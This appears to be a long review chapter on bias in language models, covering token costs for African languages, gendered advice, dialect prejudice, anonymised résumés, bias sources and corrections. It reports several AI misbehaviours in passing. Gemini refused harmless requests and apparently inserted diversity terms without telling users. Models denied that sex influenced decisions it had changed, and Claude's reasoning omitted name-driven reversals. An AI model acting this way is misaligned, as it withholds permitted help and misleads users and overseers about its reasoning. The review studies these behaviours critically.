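Models have learned from less text in languages other than English, which is a problem for people who write in those languages. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a Stanford policy group's finding that models trained mostly on English make more errors and are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. It also describes a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models scored well on questions about the United States but much worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

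### What African languages cost

Developers usually pay for a language model by the token. The program that splits text into tokens has a fixed vocabulary, learned mostly from text in English and other languages common on the web. It stores many English words whole but breaks words in other languages into several pieces, and it may split a script that was rare in that text almost letter by letter.

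In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) calculated what the extra tokens cost in 19 African languages. One example is a service that handles a million requests a month, each with a 1,000-word question and a 1,000-word answer. At the June 2026 prices in the study, GPT-5 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. English needs 1.22 tokens per word, so each request costs about 1.5 cents and the service costs about $183,000 a year. Amharic needs 8.97 tokens per word, which raises the cost to about 11.2 cents per request and $1.35 million a year.

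| Language | Tokens per word | Annual bill | Average accuracy of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | $183,000 | not included |
| Hausa | 1.64 | $247,000 | 69.1% |
| Wolof | 1.85 | $277,000 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | 1.87 | $281,000 | 74.4% |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | $339,000 | 63.6% |
| Zulu | 2.75 | $412,000 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 8.97 | $1,345,000 | 59.3% |

The comparison exaggerates the gap for languages that need fewer words than English and understates it for languages that need more. Somide meant to compare texts with the same meaning, but the formula calculates the price of 1,000 words in each language. Amharic and Zulu often express in one word what English expresses in several. If 1,000 English words became 800 Amharic words, the Amharic bill would be 5.9 times the English one, not 7.4 times. Somide acknowledges that word counts distort the figures for some languages.

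Answers also take longer, because a model writes one token at a time. By Somide's figures, a 100-word answer in Amharic takes 7.4 times as long as one in English, though this is calculated from token counts rather than measured, and the same caution about word counts applies. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once has room for about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic, so an Amharic conversation or set of documents reaches the limit much sooner.

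The last column of the table shows average scores on three tests for a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across 15 languages, Somide found no relationship between token cost and accuracy. Wolof has a fairly low token cost, but GPT-4o performed poorly in it, probably because it was trained on little Wolof text. Speakers of some languages can therefore face high token costs while others face low accuracy, and fixing one problem won't necessarily fix the other.

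Model developers can reduce the extra cost. Google's Gemma 4, which has a larger vocabulary that covers the Amharic script better, uses 2.5 times as many tokens per word in Amharic as in English, compared with 7.4 times for GPT-5. People using a free chatbot don't pay for the extra tokens, but a company deciding whether to offer a health advice line in Amharic has to consider their cost.

### Advice about pay and personal conflicts

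In 2025 Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues asked several models what salary a job applicant should request, changing only the applicant's sex. In the example that drew the most attention, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 for a man and $280,000 for a woman with the same medical experience. One pair of answers is little evidence of the average gap, but Young and Matthews describe an earlier audit by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko that also found worse advice for people with names associated with women and racial minorities, and the worst for Black women. A woman who follows such advice may ask for less than her employer was willing to pay.

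In personal disputes, models seem to be harder on men. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to behaving badly and asks whether this was reasonable. In one, the user has spent money a couple had set aside to feed their bees through the winter. Ten models answered a version from a man and a version from a woman. In disputes within couples, the models put the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women, on average. GPT-5.4 did so for 90% of men and 68% of women. The models also gave women more sympathy and more explanations of why they might have acted as they did.

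In these scenarios the man always had a girlfriend or wife and the woman a boyfriend or husband, so the models may have been reacting to the victim's sex as well as the user's. In disputes in public or at work, only the user's sex changed, and the gap in full blame was about 6 points. Some of the couples' scenarios involved physical coercion, where a model might have reason to treat a man as more dangerous on average, but that can't justify blaming him more over money for bees. Gemini-3-Pro, one of the ten models tested, also scored the answers, so its own biases may have affected the measurements.

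*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026), a second benchmark from June 2026, found a smaller effect in the same direction. It tested seven models, most of them small or old, by having them choose between two people's proposals in difficult decisions at work, in families, in education and in public life. Changing only the sexes changed the decision about 6% of the time on average. Swapping the sexes of a man and a woman changed 8% of decisions, and in 69% to 99% of those, depending on the model, the model chose whichever proposal came from the woman. Because most decisions did not change, women's proposals won only 52% to 55% of the time overall. The models often reported that sex had no influence on decisions that had changed, so asking a model whether it is biased is a poor test.

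### Evidence from real use

The results on pay and conflict all come from prompts that researchers constructed for situations where a person's group might matter. Most real requests aren't like that. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou et al., OpenAI, October 2024) started from real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, so the researchers generated answers to the same requests under different names and had another model check the answers for harmful stereotypes.

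The study found no difference in overall response quality between users whose names suggested different sexes or races. Harmful stereotypes appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases on average, although the rate was higher for older models and for open-ended tasks such as writing stories. For example, when asked for simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects to a user with a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects to one with a man's name.

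This study is still some of the best evidence about everyday use, because outside researchers don't have access to millions of private conversations, but that also means they can't check its results. It covered names and requests in English, so it doesn't address the gaps by education or language. The newer tests of ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence used real products but invented patients, and neither tracked the care that real patients received.

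A low average can also coexist with serious bias in one area. If 1% of requests asked for medical decisions and 5% of those answers contained a harmful stereotype, the overall rate would be 1 in 2,000, well within OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's result is therefore reassuring for someone who wants help with an email, but not for a hospital that plans to use a language model to decide which patients to see first.

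## Do models stay fair when a person's group is implied and not stated?

Many of the tests in the last two sections state a patient's or user's race, sex or income explicitly. In real use, a model more often has to infer these from a name, a hobby or a way of writing. Post-training may have made models careful only when a person's group is stated. Developers filter openly prejudiced text out of the training data, and raters mark down openly prejudiced answers, but neither step does much about implied prejudice. A model trained this way might answer fairly when a question looks like a test of fairness and less fairly otherwise, as Lukk suspected of the models that split money equally.

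Researchers can check this by keeping the person and the question the same and changing only how the model learns the person's group.

### Dialect prejudice

Sociolinguists have long played listeners recordings in two dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted this method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They took tweets in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and paired them with translations into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They put each version into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word.

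The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to the 2023 version of GPT-4. When a prompt asked about African Americans directly, the adjectives GPT-4 favoured most were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". On average, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans that people reported in any of four surveys since 1933.

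The models also linked the dialect with jobs such as cook and guard, and linked it least with jobs such as professor and economist. An earlier version of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Among defendants who had committed murder, they sentenced to death 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

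No court would convict someone based on a tweet alone, and a model given no other evidence may rely on dialect more than it would with a full case file. But a general bias against non-standard writing does not fully explain the result. The researchers repeated the test with Appalachian English and with text full of errors, and neither accounted for the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of post-training by comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives linked directly with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The gap between the two more than doubled only because the direct answers became more favourable. Human feedback did not make the dialect associations worse, at least in this pair of models.

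Later studies have tested newer models on related questions. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini still produced stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but in a very positive tone. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (November 2026) found that a version of Gemini Flash recognised features of the dialect well, though the models overwhelmingly replied in mainstream English. Neither result shows whether a current model would still give speakers of the dialect worse jobs or harsher sentences, so the 2024 figures are best read as describing the models tested at the time.

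### Associations in models that reject stereotypes

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, started with GPT-4, which passed the usual bias tests. When a question gave too little information to blame either of two people, GPT-4 said 98% of the time that it couldn't tell. The researchers then gave it a less obvious task, adapted from a psychological test of people's automatic associations, and asked it to write "girl" or "boy" next to each of 14 school subjects.

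In a typical answer, GPT-4 gave girls five arts subjects and two sciences, and boys the reverse. The bias score is the share of girls' subjects that fit the stereotype, plus the share of boys' subjects that fit it, minus 1. This answer scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of 0 means no pattern, and 1 means every assignment fits the stereotype. When GPT-4 sorted pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black", it scored 1.

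Sorting tasks like these encourage pattern-matching, and "black" and "white" are also colours with their own associations. The bias was weaker when the researchers used African names. A second set of tasks, which required decisions, is more informative. In one, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and recommended who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to recommend Ben for the management workshop.

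Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, decisions went against the disadvantaged group more often than chance. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests a rate of about 61%, where 50% would be neutral. The bias was smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. In that setting, it recommended science to female students 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

Bai and colleagues also found these associations in GPT-4o, which was then new. Their results show that a model can pass an obvious test of bias and fail a subtler one. But many of the subtler prompts still named the group or used a name that clearly signalled it, so they mostly disguised the purpose of the question. The 2026 hiring audits described earlier also had newer models compare applicants side by side, and found no clear racial gap.

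### The puzzle experiment

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tried to change only how a model learns someone's identity. They used 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, and three annotators marked which option was better for the person described. In one dilemma, a teacher must decide whether to report a friend who bullies students. The person described is the friend, who is better off if the teacher stays silent.

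Fourteen models first answered with no information about anyone's race or sex. In the labelled version, the prompt then described four people, A to D, with labels such as "man, Asian", and asked what the teacher should do if A was the friend, then B, and so on. In the puzzle version, the model had to work out the same identities from clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian". Each puzzle had only one solution.

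The researchers looked at decisions that had originally favoured the person described and counted how many switched against that person once the prompt stated or implied their identity. They also counted switches from unfavourable to favourable. Averaged over 13 models (the fourteenth refused most labelled questions), switches against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points, from about 10.3% with labels to 14.7% with the hardest puzzles. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points, from about 12.4% to 13.3%.

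Shafiei and colleagues argue that confusion alone would have raised both rates together. They call the pattern performative compliance, meaning that a model behaves fairly when a prompt resembles a fairness test and less fairly when it doesn't. But the two rates have different denominators, because the models originally favoured the person in only about a third of the dilemmas. Per 1,000 decisions, the increases amount to roughly 15 extra switches against people and 6 in their favour.

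A model that solved a puzzle wrongly would have been judging people whose race or sex it had misidentified. To check for this, the researchers had each model report the race and sex of all four people. On the hardest puzzles, the models got both right between 91% and 100% of the time, and almost all the failures were answers the researchers' software couldn't read. Only Gemini 3 Flash misidentified anyone, in 4 of 1,200 cases. Leaving out the failures didn't change the result, so mistakes in solving the puzzles can't explain it.

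Some other findings fit the hypothesis less well. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B treated people slightly better when puzzles implied their group than when labels stated it. If safety training had only taught models to appear fair, removing the labels should have reduced fairness most in the most heavily trained models. But those models had slightly smaller gaps, and small open models had the largest.

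A decision against the person is also not always bad. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described is behaving badly, and "harm" includes decisions such as reporting a bully. The change also affected nearly every group. Switches against Hispanic people rose most, by 5.7 points, compared with 4.5 for white people and 3.3 for Black people, and the rise was slightly larger for men than for women. If the labels had been suppressing prejudice against minorities in general, switches against white people and men should have risen much less than switches against everyone else.

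### Does solving a puzzle change the answer by itself?

The extra work of solving a logic puzzle might change a model's decisions, whatever the puzzle is about. To test this, Shafiei and colleagues gave six of the models puzzles of the same form about people's favourite numbers and letters, and signalled race and sex through first names instead. They also ran a version with names and no puzzle. The table shows switches in the person's favour minus switches against them, in percentage points, averaged over groups.

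| Model | Labels | Identity puzzle | Names and unrelated puzzle | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −4.8 | −10.2 | −5.8 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11.4 | +8.2 | +10.4 | −17.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | +7.6 | +1.5 | +10.1 | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −8.3 |
| Ministral 8B | +6.3 | −1.4 | −1.6 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | −5.0 | −16.0 | −14.4 | −22.3 |

The unrelated puzzle reproduced 85% to 100% of the drop for the three small models at the bottom, so solving a puzzle is a serious confound for them. It reproduced only 19% of the drop for DeepSeek and 33% for Gemini, and the researchers attribute the rest to the missing label.

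These results don't show that hiding the label is enough to make DeepSeek and Gemini less fair. The unrelated-puzzle version also conveys identity through names instead of labels, yet both models scored within about a point of their labelled results. The identity puzzle also does little to hide identity, since its clues contain words such as "woman" and "Asian". Gemini's results are especially hard to explain, because it lost 29 points when names replaced labels but only 1 point when an unrelated puzzle came with the names.

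Refusal rates give better evidence that models become more cautious when a person's group is stated. Gemma 2 9B declined to answer 99% of the questions about whether a person with a stated race and sex could be the one described, but only 1.5% when the questions followed a puzzle. A model that answers more questions isn't necessarily answering them unfairly, though. The experiment shows that a model's decisions depend on how it gets information about a person's identity. It gives only weak evidence that models discriminate more between groups when nobody states the group.

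### What survives in an anonymised résumé

Employers that anonymise job applications remove names and other obvious identifiers, and assume that the reader can then no longer tell an applicant's background. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. One version might mention Tamil and classical Indian dance, and another Mandarin and building computers.

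The 18 models could identify both ethnicity and sex from these details, scoring at least 0.91 for each on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The researchers then removed the details one kind at a time with Gemini 3 Flash. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. Languages didn't help identify sex (0.47), but adding activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

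Deleting the languages from a résumé doesn't reliably hide the applicant's ethnicity. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested what the other details reveal without them. Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Name* with 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all of which listed English as the only language. Nine open models still identified the applicant's background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the text was explicit, but with subtle hints their success ranged from 9% to 69%. Deleting fields from a form can't remove these hints, because they are spread through ordinary sentences.

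### Recovering identity and using it

A model that can work out an applicant's ethnicity when asked may still ignore it when scoring a résumé. Chen and Xiao found almost no sign that the models they tested used it. Suitability scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. However, most models shortlisted every applicant, so the shortlisting test had little chance of detecting bias.

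They also showed how a test can create a false appearance of discrimination. When models had to choose between two résumés and could not call a tie, the selection rate for minority applicants appeared to be 39% of the rate for Anglo applicants. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. Once the researchers allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared.

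Tan and colleagues allowed ties from the start and still found a gap. They had models compare each résumé containing details typical of a group with a version without those details. In the average model, the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men usually did best, and those with details typical of Indian and Malay applicants did worst. The models largely agreed on the order of the eight groups, which chance would not produce, though chance would produce some gap between the best and worst.

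It is less clear that ethnicity itself caused the gap. A robotics club may suggest technical skill as well as sex, and a model could favour the skill regardless of sex. The researchers addressed this by changing only the listed language, and the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models they tested. None of the advertisements required a particular language, but Mandarin could still be useful to an employer in Singapore, so even this result might partly reflect a judgement about skills. An applicant who speaks Malay is at a disadvantage either way, and an employer would have to decide whether the job justifies the preference.

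### What a sound test needs

To find out whether hiding a person's group changes a decision, researchers have to hold everything else constant, including how much work the model has to do. The puzzle experiment had no version that stated each person's group and included an unrelated puzzle. Comparing that version with the identity puzzle would keep the workload similar and change only how the model learns each person's group. The analysis should compare groups with one another, since a model that becomes harsher towards everybody is not discriminating.

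Details added to résumés should differ in what they reveal about the applicant's group but not in their value to the employer. For example, a treasurer of a Tamil cultural society and a treasurer of a Scottish one have shown the same skill. Researchers should check separately that the model can recognise each clue, because equal treatment is weak evidence of fairness if the model missed it. They also need to let the model rate two applicants as equal. As in any hiring audit, they should show each pair in both orders and include many borderline applicants.

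## Where does bias come from, and how well do corrections work?

An audit can show that a model scores two résumés differently. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of how developers make or use the model and keep everything else the same. Outsiders can't do this with the training of most commercial models, so they rely on open models whose developers publish the training text and saved copies of the model from different points in training.

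### Training text

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 such copies. They compared the probabilities each copy gave to the two sentences in a pair, such as one calling Italians lazy and another calling them diligent. A score of 50% means the model prefers the stereotype half the time. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The model was still learning basic language skills then. It also tended to favour a stereotype more when the words involved appeared together more often in the training text.

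That correlation doesn't establish a cause, so the researchers compared 25 models that differed only in their training text. Removing Reddit posts moved gender scores closer to 50% on both stereotype tests, which suggests that Reddit contributed to the bias.

Explanations that attribute bias to a lack of training data from some groups are often inferred rather than tested. NIST lists under-representation in training images as a possible cause of false face matches, and GPT-4o's poor results in Wolof probably reflect a shortage of Wolof text. To confirm either explanation, someone would have to retrain the same system with more data from the under-represented group.

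### Past decisions and human ratings

The admissions program at St George's Hospital is an unusually clear case of bias from labels, because an investigator could compare its output with the prejudiced staff decisions it copied.

It is harder to tell how much bias comes from the people who rate a language model's answers. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made most of the ten models they tested less favourable to older applicants. They compared each model with its own earlier version, so differences in pre-training can't explain the change. In Olmo 3, most of the change came from the stage that trains the model on example answers. Developers normally use ratings only after that stage, so raters were probably not the main cause there.

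The claim that post-training reversed hiring gaps by race and sex is also an inference, because Gao and colleagues compared different models from different years. Bone and colleagues' before-and-after comparison gives the claim limited support, because the shifts by race and sex came largely from a few unusual models. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that each stage of post-training made OLMo 3 more likely to label an invented person as female, but this doesn't show that the model would prefer to hire women.

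Studies also disagree about which stage matters most. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces bias about international conflicts to post-training, while Yahia and colleagues found that post-training barely changed overall stereotype scores. Both may be right, because raters can reward an answer about whose military action was justified, but they never see the probability a model gives to "lazy" after "Italy". Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback improved GPT-3.5's direct descriptions of African Americans without much changing its associations with their dialect. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on ratings from different groups of people.

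### The wording of a question

Users of a finished model can change its bias by rewording a question. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) compared positive and negative versions of the same stereotype, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". One of their tests describes two people but gives too little information to answer a question about them, so the right answer is "unknown".

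Across eight open models, bias on this test was about twice as large with negatively worded questions as with positively worded ones. A score of 0 means no bias, and 100 means that every answer follows the stereotype. On questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored 28 with negative wording and −13 with positive wording. An auditor who averaged the two would report a score of about 7, which would hide most of the bias found with negative wording.

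### Rebalancing data and moving thresholds

Developers can rebalance training data by adding examples from a neglected group, removing a biased source, or giving some records more weight. Amsterdam's reweighting of Smart Check evened out one kind of error but widened other gaps. Yahia and colleagues found similar side effects in language models, which they scored on two tests. Removing Reddit raised the score for race on one test and lowered it on the other. Removing any of the sources they tried raised scores for religion on one test and for physical appearance on the other. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the overall score by 3.7 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

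Some of these effects may be due to chance. Ten smaller models trained on the same text with different random seeds differed by up to 3.9 points overall and by up to 19.4 points for physical appearance. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to correct bias during pre-training, but their results don't show a reliable way to do it.

Separate thresholds are simpler because they leave the model unchanged and move only the score at which it makes a decision. This adjustment reduced accuracy almost not at all in the public programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, but it can reduce it more elsewhere. In the earlier example of a face matcher, strangers in group B had scores half a standard deviation higher than strangers in group A. Raising group B's threshold by the same amount would make false matches equally common in both groups. But if true matches have the same scores in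 both groups, averaging 2.5 standard deviations above the original threshold, the share of them that the system misses in group B would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%.

Using a separate threshold for each group also requires the system to know each person's group and use it openly, which may count as disparate treatment. Thresholds can't correct bias in advice that a model writes, because there is no score to apply them to.

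### Instructions and examples

The easiest correction is to tell a model not to discriminate. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues found that this worked well on short, simple decisions. But when Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, tested several such instructions in *Bias after Prompting*, none reduced bias consistently across models, tasks and groups.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) report hiring tests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models from 2024 or earlier. Neither a statement about diversity nor a request for reasons reliably reduced bias. However, the researchers measured bias by statistical significance, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Asking for reasons had a clearer effect on hiring overall, making the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire candidates.

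Lim and colleagues found that existing anti-bias prompts lower average bias but often leave a gap between positive and negative wordings of a question. Their own method has the model answer, rewrite the question with the opposite wording, draft a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise its answer. On questions with too little information to answer, this reduced both average bias and the gap by more than 90%. The improvement was smaller on open-ended requests, where Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 4.7% to 1.7% and the gap between wordings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points. The method needs four calls to the model for each question, so it costs more and takes longer.

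Developers can also add fairness examples to post-training, such as examples in which applicants with different names get the same good answer. Most published before-and-after comparisons cover whole stages of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of these examples. To see what post-training changes inside a model, Yahia and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of the word for a group, then restored the model's original internal values one position at a time to find which ones brought the stereotype back. Largely the same parts of the model brought it back before and after post-training. This suggests that post-training leaves most of the underlying associations in place, even when it changes a model's answers.

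### Realistic prompts and internal edits

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether anti-bias instructions still work in more realistic hiring prompts. They varied the names on about 110 real résumés for IT jobs and had models decide whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed list of fairness principles.

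With simple prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about as large after the researchers deleted all the language about diversity from Meta's description, so their cause is unclear.

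Asking models for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases, changing the name on a résumé reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter reading it would have seen no sign of bias.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information inside the model. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for text about Black people and for text about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. If v is a list of activations, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' positions along it, the edited activations are:

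v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if the two groups average 2 and 6 along the direction, the edit sets every token's value along it to 4. Two résumés that differ only in the name then have the same value along that direction, and the edit leaves the other information unchanged. The program makes this edit at every layer as the model processes the text, without retraining the model.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. The researchers found the directions using short, invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It even worked when the only clue to race was a link to a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan reduced bias by only about half and worked poorly with new prompts.

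The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points in settings where the model had not been biased.

An employer can make this edit only if it can access the model's activations. With most models sold as an online service, only the developer can do that. The study also covered only race (Black and white candidates) and gender (men and women), not age, which was the main source of unequal exclusion in Bone and colleagues' tests. The models it tested are no longer current, and Gao and colleagues' audit of newer ones used only a short prompt.

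### Gemini's images

The best-known overcorrection came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate images. Image generators often exaggerate stereotypes, and in 2022 OpenAI had responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling the users. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reports that Gemini seemed to do the same with terms such as "South Asian" and "non-binary". The evidence included a user's claim that they had persuaded Gemini to describe the process. Google did not confirm the exact terms.

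When asked for a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers, Google's Gemini generated images of a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man and an Asian man, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). Other users got racially diverse Nazi soldiers and an Indian woman as pope. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* adds that Gemini seemed to refuse all requests for white men. But its behaviour was inconsistent, and it showed white people when a Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple before Google switched the feature off.

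Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people that August, starting with paying users (*New in Gemini*).

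Adding words to a request doesn't change what an image model draws without them. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave newer generators from Google and OpenAI neutral requests such as "a person" and made 1,600 images with each. Software classified about 96% of the people in Google's images and 97% of those in OpenAI's as white. The people in Google's images were 94% women, while those in OpenAI's were 71% men. OpenAI's model drew men 99% of the time when asked for "a human being" but 28% of the time when asked for "someone".

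The figures for the share of white people may be too high. The study placed 71% of Google's images of "a person" in the two middle categories of a six-point skin-tone scale, so the software may have labelled some people white whom a viewer would not. Even so, the images that each company's model produced by default did not come close to matching the makeup of the world's population.

### When should a model treat groups differently?

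Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that treating groups identically is sometimes wrong. Their opening example is Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis. A US employer that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. A synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jewish candidates. A model that ignores religion gets both cases wrong, yet it could pass most fairness tests. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 tests and found that 32 reward models for treating groups identically.

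They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently and half for treating them equally. The first measure is the share of questions calling for different treatment that a model answers correctly. The second is the share of correct answers among all those that single out a group. For example, suppose a model correctly singles out a group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for it, and wrongly singles one out in 200 of 1,000 that don't. It scores 0.6 on the first measure and 600/800, or 0.75, on the second.

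GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the usual fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either of these measures. Anti-bias instructions nearly always lowered scores on the first measure. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation denied it after being told to be fair. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences led models to single out groups when they shouldn't have.

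Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is discrimination. A critic could add that half of their question sets depend on contested values. One question asks which group, if any, should be the focus of a greater effort to recruit management analysts, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. Someone who opposes race-conscious recruitment would choose equal treatment even if they knew all the relevant facts. The questions about law and statistics therefore support the paper's argument better than those about values.

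The argument also implies that an internal edit makes sense only for some tasks. Hiding sex from a model that screens programmers removes information it shouldn't use, but the same edit to a model used in an emergency department might make it worse at recognising which patients could be pregnant.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to judge relevance and decide in one step. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether group membership should matter before answering. This approach gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

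The study's main measure counts only questions that call for different treatment, so a model could also raise its score by singling out groups more often. The study also used only the questions about values, so a higher score partly means closer agreement with the people who wrote them. Still, the two-step method produces a separate judgement about relevance, which a hospital or employer could check against medical evidence or the law. Checking that judgement isn't enough, because correcting it did not always improve the final decision.

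## How does a training objective decide whose welfare counts?

A training objective that averages errors gives a large group more influence than a small one, even if the objective contains no reference to groups. This matters when a model can't be accurate about everyone and its errors must be larger for some people.

### One dose for a hundred patients

Suppose a clinic can stock a drug in only one strength. Ninety of its patients need 10 units, the other ten need 20, and both too much and too little do harm. A program chooses the dose x that minimises the total squared error:

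90(x − 10)² + 10(x − 20)²

The resulting dose is 11 units, which is 1 unit too much for the majority and 9 units too little for the minority. The two groups' influence balances at that dose because 90 people with an error of 1 pull it down as hard as 10 people with an error of 9 pull it up. Although nobody told the program to favour the majority, the dose ends up nine times closer to what they need because there are nine times as many of them.

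If the program counts each minority patient nine times, the dose rises to 15 and everyone has an error of 5. The total unweighted loss rises from 900 to 2,500, so a developer who looked only at the total would think the program had become much worse. If the program gives minority patients a weight of zero, the dose is 10 and the total is 1,000, only 11% above the minimum, even though the needs of ten patients have no effect on the dose. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model serves a small group well.

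If each minority patient has weight w, the dose is 10 + 10w/(9 + w). A weight of 3 gives 12.5, and a very large weight gives almost 20, twice what the majority need.

The way the program measures errors matters as much as the weights. If it adds up the sizes of the errors without squaring them, equal weights give a dose of 10, the same dose it would choose if it ignored the minority. The dose stays at 10 until each minority patient counts more than nine times as much as a majority patient, and then it jumps to 20. Squaring the errors gives the minority some influence because an error of 9 then counts 81 times as much as an error of 1.

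The conflict would disappear if the clinic could stock two strengths. Developers can sometimes do the equivalent by training a separate model for each group, but the law may prevent this. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that lawyers commonly read US credit law as barring lenders from doing so.

### Weights and constraints

Let L_g(f) be the average loss of a model f on group g, and p_g the group's share of the training data. Ordinary training minimises the sum over groups of p_g × L_g(f). Training a reward model on pooled human ratings weighs the raters in much the same way. A developer can replace the shares with chosen group weights λ_g:

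minimise Σ λ_g L_g(f)

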